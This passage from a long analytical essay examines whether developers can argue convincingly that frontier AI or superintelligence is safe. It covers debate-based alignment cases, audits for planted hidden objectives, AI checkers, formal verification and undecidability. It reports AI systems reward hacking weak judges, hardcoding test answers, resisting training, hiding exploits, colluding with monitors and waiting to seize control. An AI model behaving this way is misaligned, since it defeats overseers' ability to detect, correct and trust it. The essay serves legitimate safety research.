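The scope of the case was also unclear. DeepMind did not define severe harm, and it limited the case to "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case in approving the model or had published it as research. They judged it by the standard for a real decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant it as a sketch, but the evidence is weak either way. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for publishing the case at all, and said the gaps reflected the state of the field.

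DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, so it expired long ago. Any case of this type goes out of date quickly, because developers are working to improve planning and awareness of context, which make a model more useful.

### Why confidence falls as a case grows

Even a safety case with good evidence at every step can leave a lot of doubt about the whole. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated how much doubt can remain, using a method called Assurance 2.0. The engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby devised the method. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they ask anyone writing a safety case to record each doubt and how it was dealt with, and to use those records when judging confidence in the case.

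If a claim depends on n steps that must all hold, and step i has probability pᵢ, the simplest estimate multiplies them:

confidence = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

This assumes that the steps are independent. A more cautious method adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1:

confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)].

This lower bound holds even if the doubts are related, but it gives no assurance when they add up to more than 1.

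Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on part of a published template for arguing that a model would not help hackers. Nobody can test a model for unimagined types of attack, so the template relies on the claim that the developer would notice a new type and take the model offline within seven days. That claim rests on three narrower ones, to which Barrett and colleagues gave illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, which multiply to 43%. After they allowed for doubt in the four steps that connect the evidence to the claims and the claims to each other, confidence fell to 20% by the first method and zero by the second.

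To be 95% confident in this small part of the case, a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each of the seven items. The requirement gets stricter as the case gets longer:

| Steps that must all hold | Confidence if each is 95% certain | Confidence if each is 99% certain | Certainty needed in each for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70% | 93% | 99.27% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 99.74% |
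| 50 | 8% | 61% | 99.90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 99.95% |

A full safety case can easily have dozens of steps. Shortening it would not help, because leaving out a step hides the doubt about that step without removing it.

Low confidence in a safety argument does not imply a high chance of disaster. If a developer is 20% confident that every step holds, there is an 80% chance that at least one fails, but the system may be safe even if one does. Even high confidence may not be enough, because a small chance that the argument is flawed can add far more risk than the argument itself allows, as Ord and colleagues showed.

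Giving several arguments for the same claim helps only if they are unlikely to share a flaw. In the coding-agent example, the agent's hacking ability threatened both layers of protection.

Assessors also need a way to estimate the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues suggest using a panel of language models in place of human experts, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but does not make them accurate. In SaferAI's study of cybercrime, the simulated experts gave ranges that were too narrow. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves doubt that reliable absolute figures will often be possible. Barrett and colleagues still recommend estimating the probabilities because doing so improves the case.

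Another approach avoids probabilities by counting doubts. If reviewers have raised ten doubts and the author has resolved eight, confidence is "8 out of 10". *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that this score is not a probability, and that the method does not define how much confidence each resolved doubt adds. Either of the two remaining doubts could be enough to invalidate the case, and a careless search that missed unresolved doubts would produce a higher score than a thorough one.

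### When the author wants the answer to be yes

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod with a Ministry of Defence team, and the defence company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser.

In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, blamed "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism" for a safety case that "missed the key dangers". In a later speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) described a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. The documents were long and obscure, with too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, and they started from the assumption that it was safe. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*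 lists further failings from the report, including audits that checked the process for producing the case rather than whether the case was right. An outside adviser is therefore not enough if nobody looks for the danger.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem lies in the method as well as in how people use it. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warned that people whose task is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In a 2014 email to other safety engineers, she contrasted this with a prescribed process, which does not let a company choose what to show the regulator or leave out bad news.

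Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection. They reject some other objections as based on false premises, such as the belief that companies write a safety case only at the end of development. Leveson's alternative is also hard to apply to advanced AI, because nobody knows what process a regulator should prescribe to make a neural network safe. But her warning may apply even more strongly to AI, because a company often has a product ready and competitors close behind, and its safety case may be all that stands in the way of a launch.

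Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for dangers. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* explains that he also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and "home-grown" rather than bought from a contractor. The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, and he welcomed its promise of a new approach to safety cases. But the ministry later rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues.

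Clymer and colleagues revived the term "risk case" for AI with a different meaning. They want independent experts to write a risk case against the system, the developer to write a safety case for it, and a regulator to decide between the two, as in a trial. The regulator would fund the experts so that the risk case gets at least as much effort as the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that the ministry had rejected them. Their point about the history is fair, but it is a weak argument against commissioning an opposing case, since the ministry was considering a different proposal.

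The reviewers of DeepMind's case worked somewhat like Clymer's opponents. Following Leveson, they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They recommend that outsiders list the ways a system could cause harm before reading the developer's list, so that the developer's list does not limit what they think of. They also recommend "counter-cases", structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. In one of their own, they argued that tests of a finished model are not enough without evidence about the company, including how it controls updates and whether anyone can overrule commercial pressure. Reviewers also need access to the developer. These reviewers had little contact with DeepMind, and spent part of their time reconstructing descriptions of the system that the company could have supplied.

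### Two reforms proposed in 2026

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of its substance. They object mainly that most published work on AI safety cases is about the decision to deploy a finished model, whereas engineers in other industries begin the case when development starts and maintain it until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout its development, and successful tests are only part of the evidence. They think a developer who only tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong risks producing safety that exists only on paper.

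Under their proposal, a developer would start by listing hazards. It would remove those it could, reduce the rest, and have a named person accept whatever risk remained. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon. The developer cannot remove every relevant fact from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse such requests and adds further safeguards for when it doesn't. Training on human ratings can also make a model flatter its users, and somebody has to accept that side effect or work to reduce it. In their example of a full case, each hazard gets separate arguments for development, deployment and the period afterwards.

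Starting a safety case early suits superintelligence, because the important decision comes before anyone has built the system. But a well-structured safety case can still rest on weak evidence. Feakins and colleagues say the study by OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, but the models in that study often suspected they were being tested. They also recognise that any chance of human extinction seems to make the risk infinite, and suggest that the British duty to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" resolves this. But that duty only allows people to omit a precaution if it is grossly disproportionate to the risk, and no precaution is grossly disproportionate to an infinite one. Somebody still has to put a finite value on what could be lost, or set a maximum acceptable risk.

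The other reform addresses a newer problem, which is that an AI model can now write a coherent safety case that nobody at the company understands. A good case used to show that at least the people who wrote it understood the system, since they could hardly have written it otherwise. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) proposes that whoever approves a system should have to show that they understand it.

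The company would first explain why its understanding is good enough. It would check that the argument is consistent, that it rests on facts, and that it agrees with outside sources, or explain why it doesn't. It would also list the argument's simplifications and show that each is accurate enough for the decision. For instance, an argument might treat a monitor as independent of the model it watches, which is harmless only if the two rarely make the same mistakes.

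The decision-maker would then write a "Personal Understanding Statement", a small safety case for the claim that they understand enough to decide. It covers the system, the safety argument, the decision itself and why they have framed it that way. For each, they must show that they can explain it, reason about it, predict the effects of changes, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

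Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. They played the roles of the staff and found that gaps in understanding led them to change the system and the safety argument as well as the paperwork. They also devised tests for the decision-maker but have not tried them on anyone, so it is unknown whether the tests can distinguish an executive who understands a case from one who has rehearsed it. An AI model could end up drafting such a statement too, unless an examiner questions the executive in person.

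## Arguing for the safety of a system more capable than its examiners

A developer cannot argue that a superintelligence is unable to cause a catastrophe, because by definition it has the abilities needed to cause one. Arguments that rely on outside restraints weaken as the system becomes more capable than the people and software restraining it. If the developer defers to an AI adviser, it still has to determine whether to trust the adviser. The developer therefore has to argue that the superintelligence itself is trustworthy.

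### Evidence from training

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to argue from the training process. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote it, now wants a pause. The paper describes a hypothetical company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for AI research. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. The main worry is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

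The company trains the agent by debate. Two copies argue about an answer, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards that copy. In the sketch, the judge is a model that imitates human judges. Debating every point would take far too long, so the debaters follow one line of disagreement down to a question small enough for the judge to settle. Buhl and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where you can learn a lot about who is better from a single game between strong players, although it follows only one of countless possible sequences of moves.

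Their argument has four main claims:

- Training has taught both debaters to play about as well as they can.
- When both play that well, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
- The error rate stays low in use, because the company keeps debating the agent's work and retraining it.
- The agent cannot do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The first claim assumes that the model does not hold back during training. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that a model tries, so a debater that never used its best counterarguments would not learn to use them. Buhl and colleagues want a guarantee against this but do not know how to get one. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) have since shown in *Exploration Hacking* that models can be trained to resist reinforcement learning, though simple forms of resistance were detectable.

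The second claim assumes that debate rewards honesty even when the judge is weaker than the debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind by training a model on maths problems with a weaker model as judge. When the judge graded solutions alone, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first figure and the last.

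This success depended on a word limit for the critic. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words solved the problem but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The researchers could detect this exploitation because maths problems have known answers, which most research questions do not.

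The judge must also be free of consistent biases, since the debaters would learn to exploit them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports experiments on unfamiliar scientific topics with 507 people, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two AI models raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while questioning a single AI expert did not help. They were choosing between two statements, so 57.6% is only a little better than guessing. Weighted voting among several judges reached 65.3% accuracy.

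Debate helped AI judges less than human judges, and the AI result matters more for a safety case that relies on a simulated judge. In one setting, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90% with debate, but that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. In most settings, AI judges showed no improvement comparable to that of humans. There is some evidence that honesty helps debaters. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when defending what they believed, although they could produce more elaborate and higher-quality arguments when arguing the opposite side.

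A dishonest debater might also win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time. To prevent this, the sketch relies on a protocol from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater breaks an answer into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability. The first debater then disputes one of the probabilities and must say whether it is too high or too low. An honest estimator can beat any false argument under these rules, but the protocol gives no answer if slightly different probabilities would change the conclusion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) therefore describes it as a solution for problems that break down in a sufficiently stable way. Nobody knows how many real research questions break down this way, and Buhl and colleagues left a blank where the evidence would go.

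The fourth claim is the hardest to extend to superintelligence. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, errs on 1 in 1,000 of them, and needs 50 bad actions to sabotage the research. It would make about ten errors, too few to succeed. If one bad action were enough, the error rate would have to be 1 in 10 billion to keep the risk per run at 1 in a million. The errors could also all fall in the same run, which a low average would hide.

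Buhl and colleagues accept that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably operate in settings where even a few errors could do harm. Retraining after an error is also useless if the error was irreversible. They suggest ways to extend the case, such as having the system propose many actions and debating them before it carries any out, but they conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". Later tests have made the argument's second claim more plausible but its reliance on AI judges less so.

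### Evidence from inside the network

Evidence from training doesn't settle what a model learned, so researchers also look for hidden aims in the finished model. They test how well this works by planting an aim in a model and asking people or AI agents who haven't been told the aim to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, a 2025 experiment, three of four teams of researchers found the planted aim.

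A larger test gave less encouraging results. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, in 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They varied how they planted each behaviour and how they trained the model not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what had been planted. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

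The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with conversation alone. The best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools, though they helped in some cases. On one group of models, for example, the investigator found the opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes internal activity in words. The hardest models to investigate had learned their behaviour from demonstrations and then received the stronger of two types of training against confessing. The average success rate on these was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points.

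The investigator sometimes had the right evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. A tool showed activity inside the model related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

These hit rates limit how much a clean audit can prove. If an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and audits find such aims 58% of the time with no false alarms, a clean audit lowers the estimate to about 4.5%. With a hit rate of 22.2%, the estimate falls only to 8%. To lower the estimate from 10% to 1 in a million, an audit would have to miss no more than about one in 110,000 hidden aims. Repeating the audit helps only if later attempts can find what the first one missed.

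The conditions were also easier than they would be with a superintelligence. Every model had something to find, and the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was newer and generally more capable than the models it examined. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that aims planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) supports that warning. The researchers used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easily the tools found a quirk still depended heavily on the training method. Quirks mixed into a model's original training, as might happen by accident, were often among the hardest to find.

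One newer tool translates a model's internal activity into ordinary English. A first model describes a pattern of activity, a second tries to reconstruct the pattern from the description, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. Companies already use this tool before releasing models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that when an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview removed evidence of an exploit, the tool described the model as trying to avoid detection. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a test on a model with a planted motive. According to *Anthropic's NLA Auditor Experiment*, a blog post by the software vendor MindStudio, auditors found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it.

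*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the tool's score measures how well the reconstructed numbers match the originals, and a close match does not show that the description is true. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a reward for accuracy near the end of training. But they also found that longer training could make the tool worse at some auditing tasks even as its reconstructions improved.

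An auditor also needs to know what a model would do in untested circumstances. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether three tools for reading internal activity could help predict this. They collected odd behaviours that nobody had planted and asked an AI model whether a particular change to the prompt would alter each one. Its predictions were no more accurate with the tools than with the transcript alone. The English descriptions of the internal activity usually included both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

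Asking the model about its aims is not a reliable way to learn them. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary Llama model with no planted aim falsely confessed on 4 of 22 questions, including one about whether it had a hidden objective.

### Extrapolation from weaker models

A developer could also argue that its earlier models behaved well and that the next one, trained the same way, will too. This argument works only if the training keeps rewarding the right behaviour after the model becomes more capable than its judges. The earlier models must also have behaved well because of their aims, rather than because they lacked the ability or opportunity to gain from misbehaving. The tests used to judge them must remain valid, and the new model's abilities must not put it in situations where the old training no longer produces good behaviour.

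The DeepMind debate experiment gives some support on the first point. The model started slightly below its judge at maths and then overtook it, and debate still kept the judge reliable. But the gap was small, since the judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself and the trained model about 75%. A superintelligence would be much further ahead of any human judge.

In Gray Swan's tests, one of OpenAI's strongest models had the lowest rate of cheating, which is evidence that misbehaviour does not simply grow with ability. But the low rate could also reflect a better ability to recognise tests. Good behaviour does not always carry over to new settings either, since agents that rarely cheated alone often cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

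Tests can also stop working as models improve. Bazzani and Mossing built some of their tests around facts that a small model seemed to register but could not report well, such as the native language of an essay's author. Claude Opus 4.8 was much better at working these out from the text, so the same tests could not show whether a tool reveals what Opus knows but does not report. Researchers can build harder tests for each generation, but then they cannot directly compare it with the previous one. For a superintelligence, they would need to find facts that it knows but does not report, and that they can verify.

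### The first attempt that counts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known proponent of the argument that people will get only one chance to make superintelligence safe. An AI system below some level of ability would fail if it tried to take control, and its developers could correct it, but a system above that level would succeed and nobody could correct it afterwards. All the evidence about the first system above that level will come from systems below it. If an earlier system had dangerous aims and understood its situation, it would have had a reason to behave well until it could take control, so its good record would show only that it had not yet had a realistic opportunity.

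The usual reply is that capability grows in steps small enough to learn from. A system just below the dangerous level resembles one just above it, so developers can learn much of what they need to know about the second by studying the first. Systems would probably make clumsy attempts to resist control before any made a competent one, which would warn developers. Early systems could also help with research on making later ones safe. Buhl and colleagues see this as one of the main uses for their case, because a company might be able to run such a system where a few errors do little harm.

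Increasing capability in small steps can make the first critical attempt less of a leap, though it does not remove it. Small steps help most if a model's aims change gradually and it is bad at hiding them. They help much less if the model has had the same aims for several generations and is waiting for a chance to act on them, because a small gain in ability or access could then cause a large change in behaviour. Developers also need time to study each generation before they build the next, and competition may not allow it.

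A model that passed every audit and then pursued a hidden aim once it had more access would be strong evidence for the first-attempt argument, especially if researchers then found the same aim in its earlier versions. It would also be strong evidence if auditors succeeded less often as models became more capable than the investigators and tools used to examine them.

The stepwise view would gain support if researchers published forecasts of how each new generation would behave, including when given new kinds of access, and the forecasts kept coming true. It would also gain support if auditors using only weaker models kept finding planted aims in stronger ones. Researchers could run the second test now by repeating *AuditBench* with progressively weaker investigators and stronger targets.

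A run of correct forecasts would still leave some doubt about the final step. By the simple track-record formula that Littlewood and Strigini used for software, the chance that the next forecast is wrong after 20 correct ones in a row is about 1 in 22. A good explanation of why the forecasts worked could reduce that chance a lot, but it would have to hold for a system that could benefit from proving it wrong.

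### AI systems that write or check the case

A safety case for superintelligence might be too long and technical for people to write or check without AI. An AI checker can read every log, look for gaps in the argument and repeat an investigation thousands of times. The *AuditBench* experiments involved more than 11,000 audits, far more than human teams could have done.

Developers already rely on AI for much of their work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. They quote an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". In their view, approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless.

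Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick important pieces of work and have the people responsible explain them without AI help. If the explanation fell short, development of that work would stop until the problem was fixed. The same rule could apply to a safety case. However, Bodkin and colleagues would not expect staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the field understands. A trustworthiness argument depends on those causes, so a team could pass the audit without knowing whether its model was trustworthy.

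People therefore have to show that an AI checker is trustworthy before relying on its verdict. Otherwise, a checker with dangerous aims could approve a dangerous system, and its approval would look the same as an honest one. Buhl and colleagues recognise that the simulated judge in their own safety case might scheme with the agent it is judging, and they suggest showing that the judge lacks the ability to do so. But a judge weak enough to pass that test may be too weak to follow the debate, and Carro and colleagues found that debate often failed to help weaker AI judges.

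Adding more checkers does not solve the problem if they share a fault. Suppose an honest checker misses 10% of serious flaws, and there is a 5% chance that all the checkers have dangerous aims and would approve anything. One checker would let a serious flaw through 14.5% of the time. Two checkers would reduce this to about 6% if they make independent mistakes when honest, but adding more could never reduce it below 5%. Checkers from different developers would help if their training was different enough to make a shared fault unlikely.

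Examiners could first plant flaws in safety cases and count how many the checker found. This would measure its skill at finding flaws that people know how to create, but would not show that it would report a flaw it had a reason to conceal. That would require a separate argument that the checker is trustworthy, which people would have to be able to assess without its help.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes an oversight method that does not assume, as debate normally does, that one of two debaters is truthful. The examiner saves the state of an AI model, asks it a question, restores the saved state and asks another. Unless the model can store notes elsewhere, it has no memory of its first answer and cannot adjust the second to fit it. In a small experiment with image recognition, the examiner needed about 76 spot checks to verify calculations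 that used up to 67 million separate judgements.

The method works only when a small fraction of wrong judgements would not change the conclusion. A model then has to give many wrong answers to get a false conclusion accepted, and random checks will probably catch one. Safety cases rarely have this property, because a single wrong judgement about a necessary step can make a dangerous system look safe.

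## Mathematical proof of safety and the theorems against it

A formal proof would remove the need to trust an AI checker, because a short program can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, whether or not the proof's author was honest. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) points to a 300-line proof checker. People could study those lines once and then accept a million-page proof from a superintelligence they didn't trust, though they would still have to understand what it proved.

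### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of this standard. Its co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. A "guaranteed safe" system needs three things besides the AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A formal specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

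One proposed example is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification would forbid sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or a toxin, the world model would relate molecular structure to disease, and the verifier would check each order. The AI can remain a black box if the verifier checks every output before it takes effect. The certificate can be a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, as a risk ceiling requires, and need not guarantee perfect safety.

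Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The scale for world models runs from having no model, through simulators nobody can inspect, to models derived from the laws of physics. The most ambitious specification "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". The scale for verifiers has eleven levels, from no quantitative guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read, and only the top three give strong guarantees. Most of the evidence AI companies now collect would rank near the bottom.

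Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proof to most of the world's important machinery. Each program would come with a proof that it meets its specification, an idea from the 1990s called proof-carrying code, and chips would run only programs that had one. AI would discover the algorithms, write the code and find the proofs, while people kept control of the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most powerful systems in use would not be neural networks, which look too messy to verify. A network would learn a task, and other AI tools would then extract what it had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. They argue that this need not reduce performance, because neural networks are special in how they learn rather than how they run. But nobody has a complete account of how even one large model works, so rewriting one this way is still only a hope.

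Russell also wants AI to be safe by construction. He compares today's approach to waiting for an alien spaceship to land and then trying to make its contents safe. He would build AI from parts that engineers understand, so that they could analyze the whole as they analyze an airliner. He suggests, for example, a "formal oracle", an AI that only chooses the next valid step in a proof. It could not lie, because everything it produced would follow from the premises people had given it.

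### A proof about a water tank

A tank holds 100 litres. Once a minute, a controller reads the water level, opens the inlet valve if the level is below 80 litres, and closes it otherwise. An open valve lets in at most 10 litres a minute and a closed one lets in nothing. Water may drain out at any time. The specification is that the tank never overflows.

Suppose the level starts at 90 litres or less. There are two cases:

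- If the level is below 80, the valve opens, and a minute later the level is below 90.
- If the level is between 80 and 90, the valve closes and the level cannot rise.

Either way, the level at the next reading is still 90 or less, so the same argument applies to every minute that follows. This short proof covers an unlimited period and every possible pattern of drainage, which no amount of testing could do.

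The proof assumes that the sensor is accurate. If the sensor reads up to 10 litres too low, the tank is still safe, because the valve can be open only when the true level is below 90. If it reads 15 litres too low, the valve can be open at almost 95 litres and the tank can overflow, even though every step of the proof is valid. A stuck valve or a hose through the lid could also make the tank overflow. The specification also has gaps, because a controller that never opened the valve would satisfy it, and so would one that emptied the tank into the basement.

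Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a system with a valid proof will stay safe for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the model of the tank had a one in a million chance of being wrong each minute, the proof would guarantee only a 59% chance of a year without an overflow. The true chance could be much higher, since most errors in the model would do no harm. A superintelligence with bad aims is a harder case, because it might look for situations where the model is wrong. Human hackers already do this, and have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware. For instance, reading one row of a memory chip repeatedly can change the data in the next row, which a proof about the software would normally assume can't happen.

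Critics object that the world is too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that an explicit world model at least lets others challenge them. That is a good answer. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must itself be able to predict the world, so accurate models must be possible. But the AI's model might be in a form that nobody else could read or check.

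People are especially hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things each person might do and requiring the AI to be safe whichever of them the person does. A narrow range could leave out what somebody actually does, but a very wide one would make the verifier block almost everything, since even an ordinary email could lead to disaster if the recipient might do anything in response.

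### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

Engineers routinely prove properties like the tank's for drone and robot controllers. For neural networks, researchers most often try to prove local robustness. They take one image that the network classifies correctly, let every pixel vary slightly, and try to prove that no such variation changes the answer.

A network's input has a fixed length, so a computer could in principle try every possible input. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that an input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values. For a grey image of only 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, that is about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images.

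Verifiers avoid this by working with ranges. If an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a unit that doubles it must produce something between 0.8 and 1.2. But the calculated ranges become too wide as they pass through the network. Suppose two units copy this input and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The result is always zero, but a verifier that tracks only ranges calculates a range of −0.2 to 0.2. When the ranges are too wide to settle the question, the verifier divides the problem into cases, often according to whether a particular unit is on or off. With 300 such units there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, though good verifiers can rule out most of them in large groups.

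A well-known test problem of about that size is a set of networks, each with 300 units and five inputs, that advise an aircraft on how to avoid a collision. Researchers have proved, for example, that within a certain range of distances and speeds the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

Developers of verifiers compare their tools in a yearly contest. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended problem sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Over the years, the contest's networks have ranged from a few hundred units to an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The problems for that classifier allow only small changes to the picture. The largest language models have thousands of times as many weights.

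The limited scope of these proofs may be a bigger obstacle than the size of the network. A proof of local robustness covers one image and its close neighbours, and the next image needs another proof. Loss of control would result from a long series of actions and from how people and other computers responded to them. Without a world model, a verifier can prove only how a network's outputs depend on its inputs, so it cannot rule out such an outcome. Melo and colleagues add that even a guarantee about a single output can fail once a developer runs the model in a loop as an agent, because the number of steps may have no limit.

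Even Russell's much narrower rule, that a system must not copy itself without permission, is hard to state exactly, because it would have to specify whether a compressed copy counts, or a new model trained on the old one's answers. Nobody has published a proof that a large language model satisfies either this rule or the broader property.

### Why no checker works for every program

Some researchers argue that a proof of safety for superintelligence is impossible in principle. The best-known argument is by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. It builds on a result from 1936, when Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Their argument goes as follows:

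1. Suppose somebody has a checker that always decides correctly whether a program will harm people.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T stops, and otherwise it never does.
4. By applying the checker to the new program, one could therefore find out whether T stops. This would work for every T, which Turing proved to be impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

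In the early 1950s the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved the same result for every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, not just harm. Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 1,000 lines.

Melo and colleagues illustrate the problem more directly with a program that contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the program's own code. If the checker answers "safe", the program does something harmful, and if it answers "harmful", the program does nothing, so the checker is wrong either way.

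Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence could run any program. Predicting whether it will do harm would then require predicting every program. They accept that people could use approximate methods with a small error rate. In an early version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), they acknowledged that people run billions of programs without proof of safety and are rightly confident that their phones will not start a nuclear war. They doubted that the same confidence would be justified for superintelligence.

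The theorem makes it harder to approve harmless programs than to refuse harmful ones. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who must stop programs from opening a safe. The gatekeeper can catch any violation by running the program for long enough, but no set of rules whose verdicts a machine can check will clear every program that obeys. One of his programs looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe only if it finds one. This program is harmless if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when he wrote in November. Limiting how long programs can run makes all of them checkable, but checking some programs takes about as long as the limit itself.

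Pérez-Acle also simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty arises mainly with programs designed to cause it. This is reassuring about ordinary software, but less so about a superintelligence, which could write such a program on purpose.

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) makes a broader argument, drawing on several fields and concentrating on what Roman Yampolskiy considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that people can fully verify a program as simple as noughts and crosses. For the worst case, he concludes that AI can become safer but never 100% safe, and that this is not good enough when human survival is at stake. But every risk ceiling permits some risk, and the impossibility of certainty does not show that the risk must be above one in a billion. His objection about the burden of proof is harder to answer.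 He objects that researchers work on controlling superintelligence although no one has shown that control is possible even in principle. A developer who had to justify building a superintelligence would need to show that it is.

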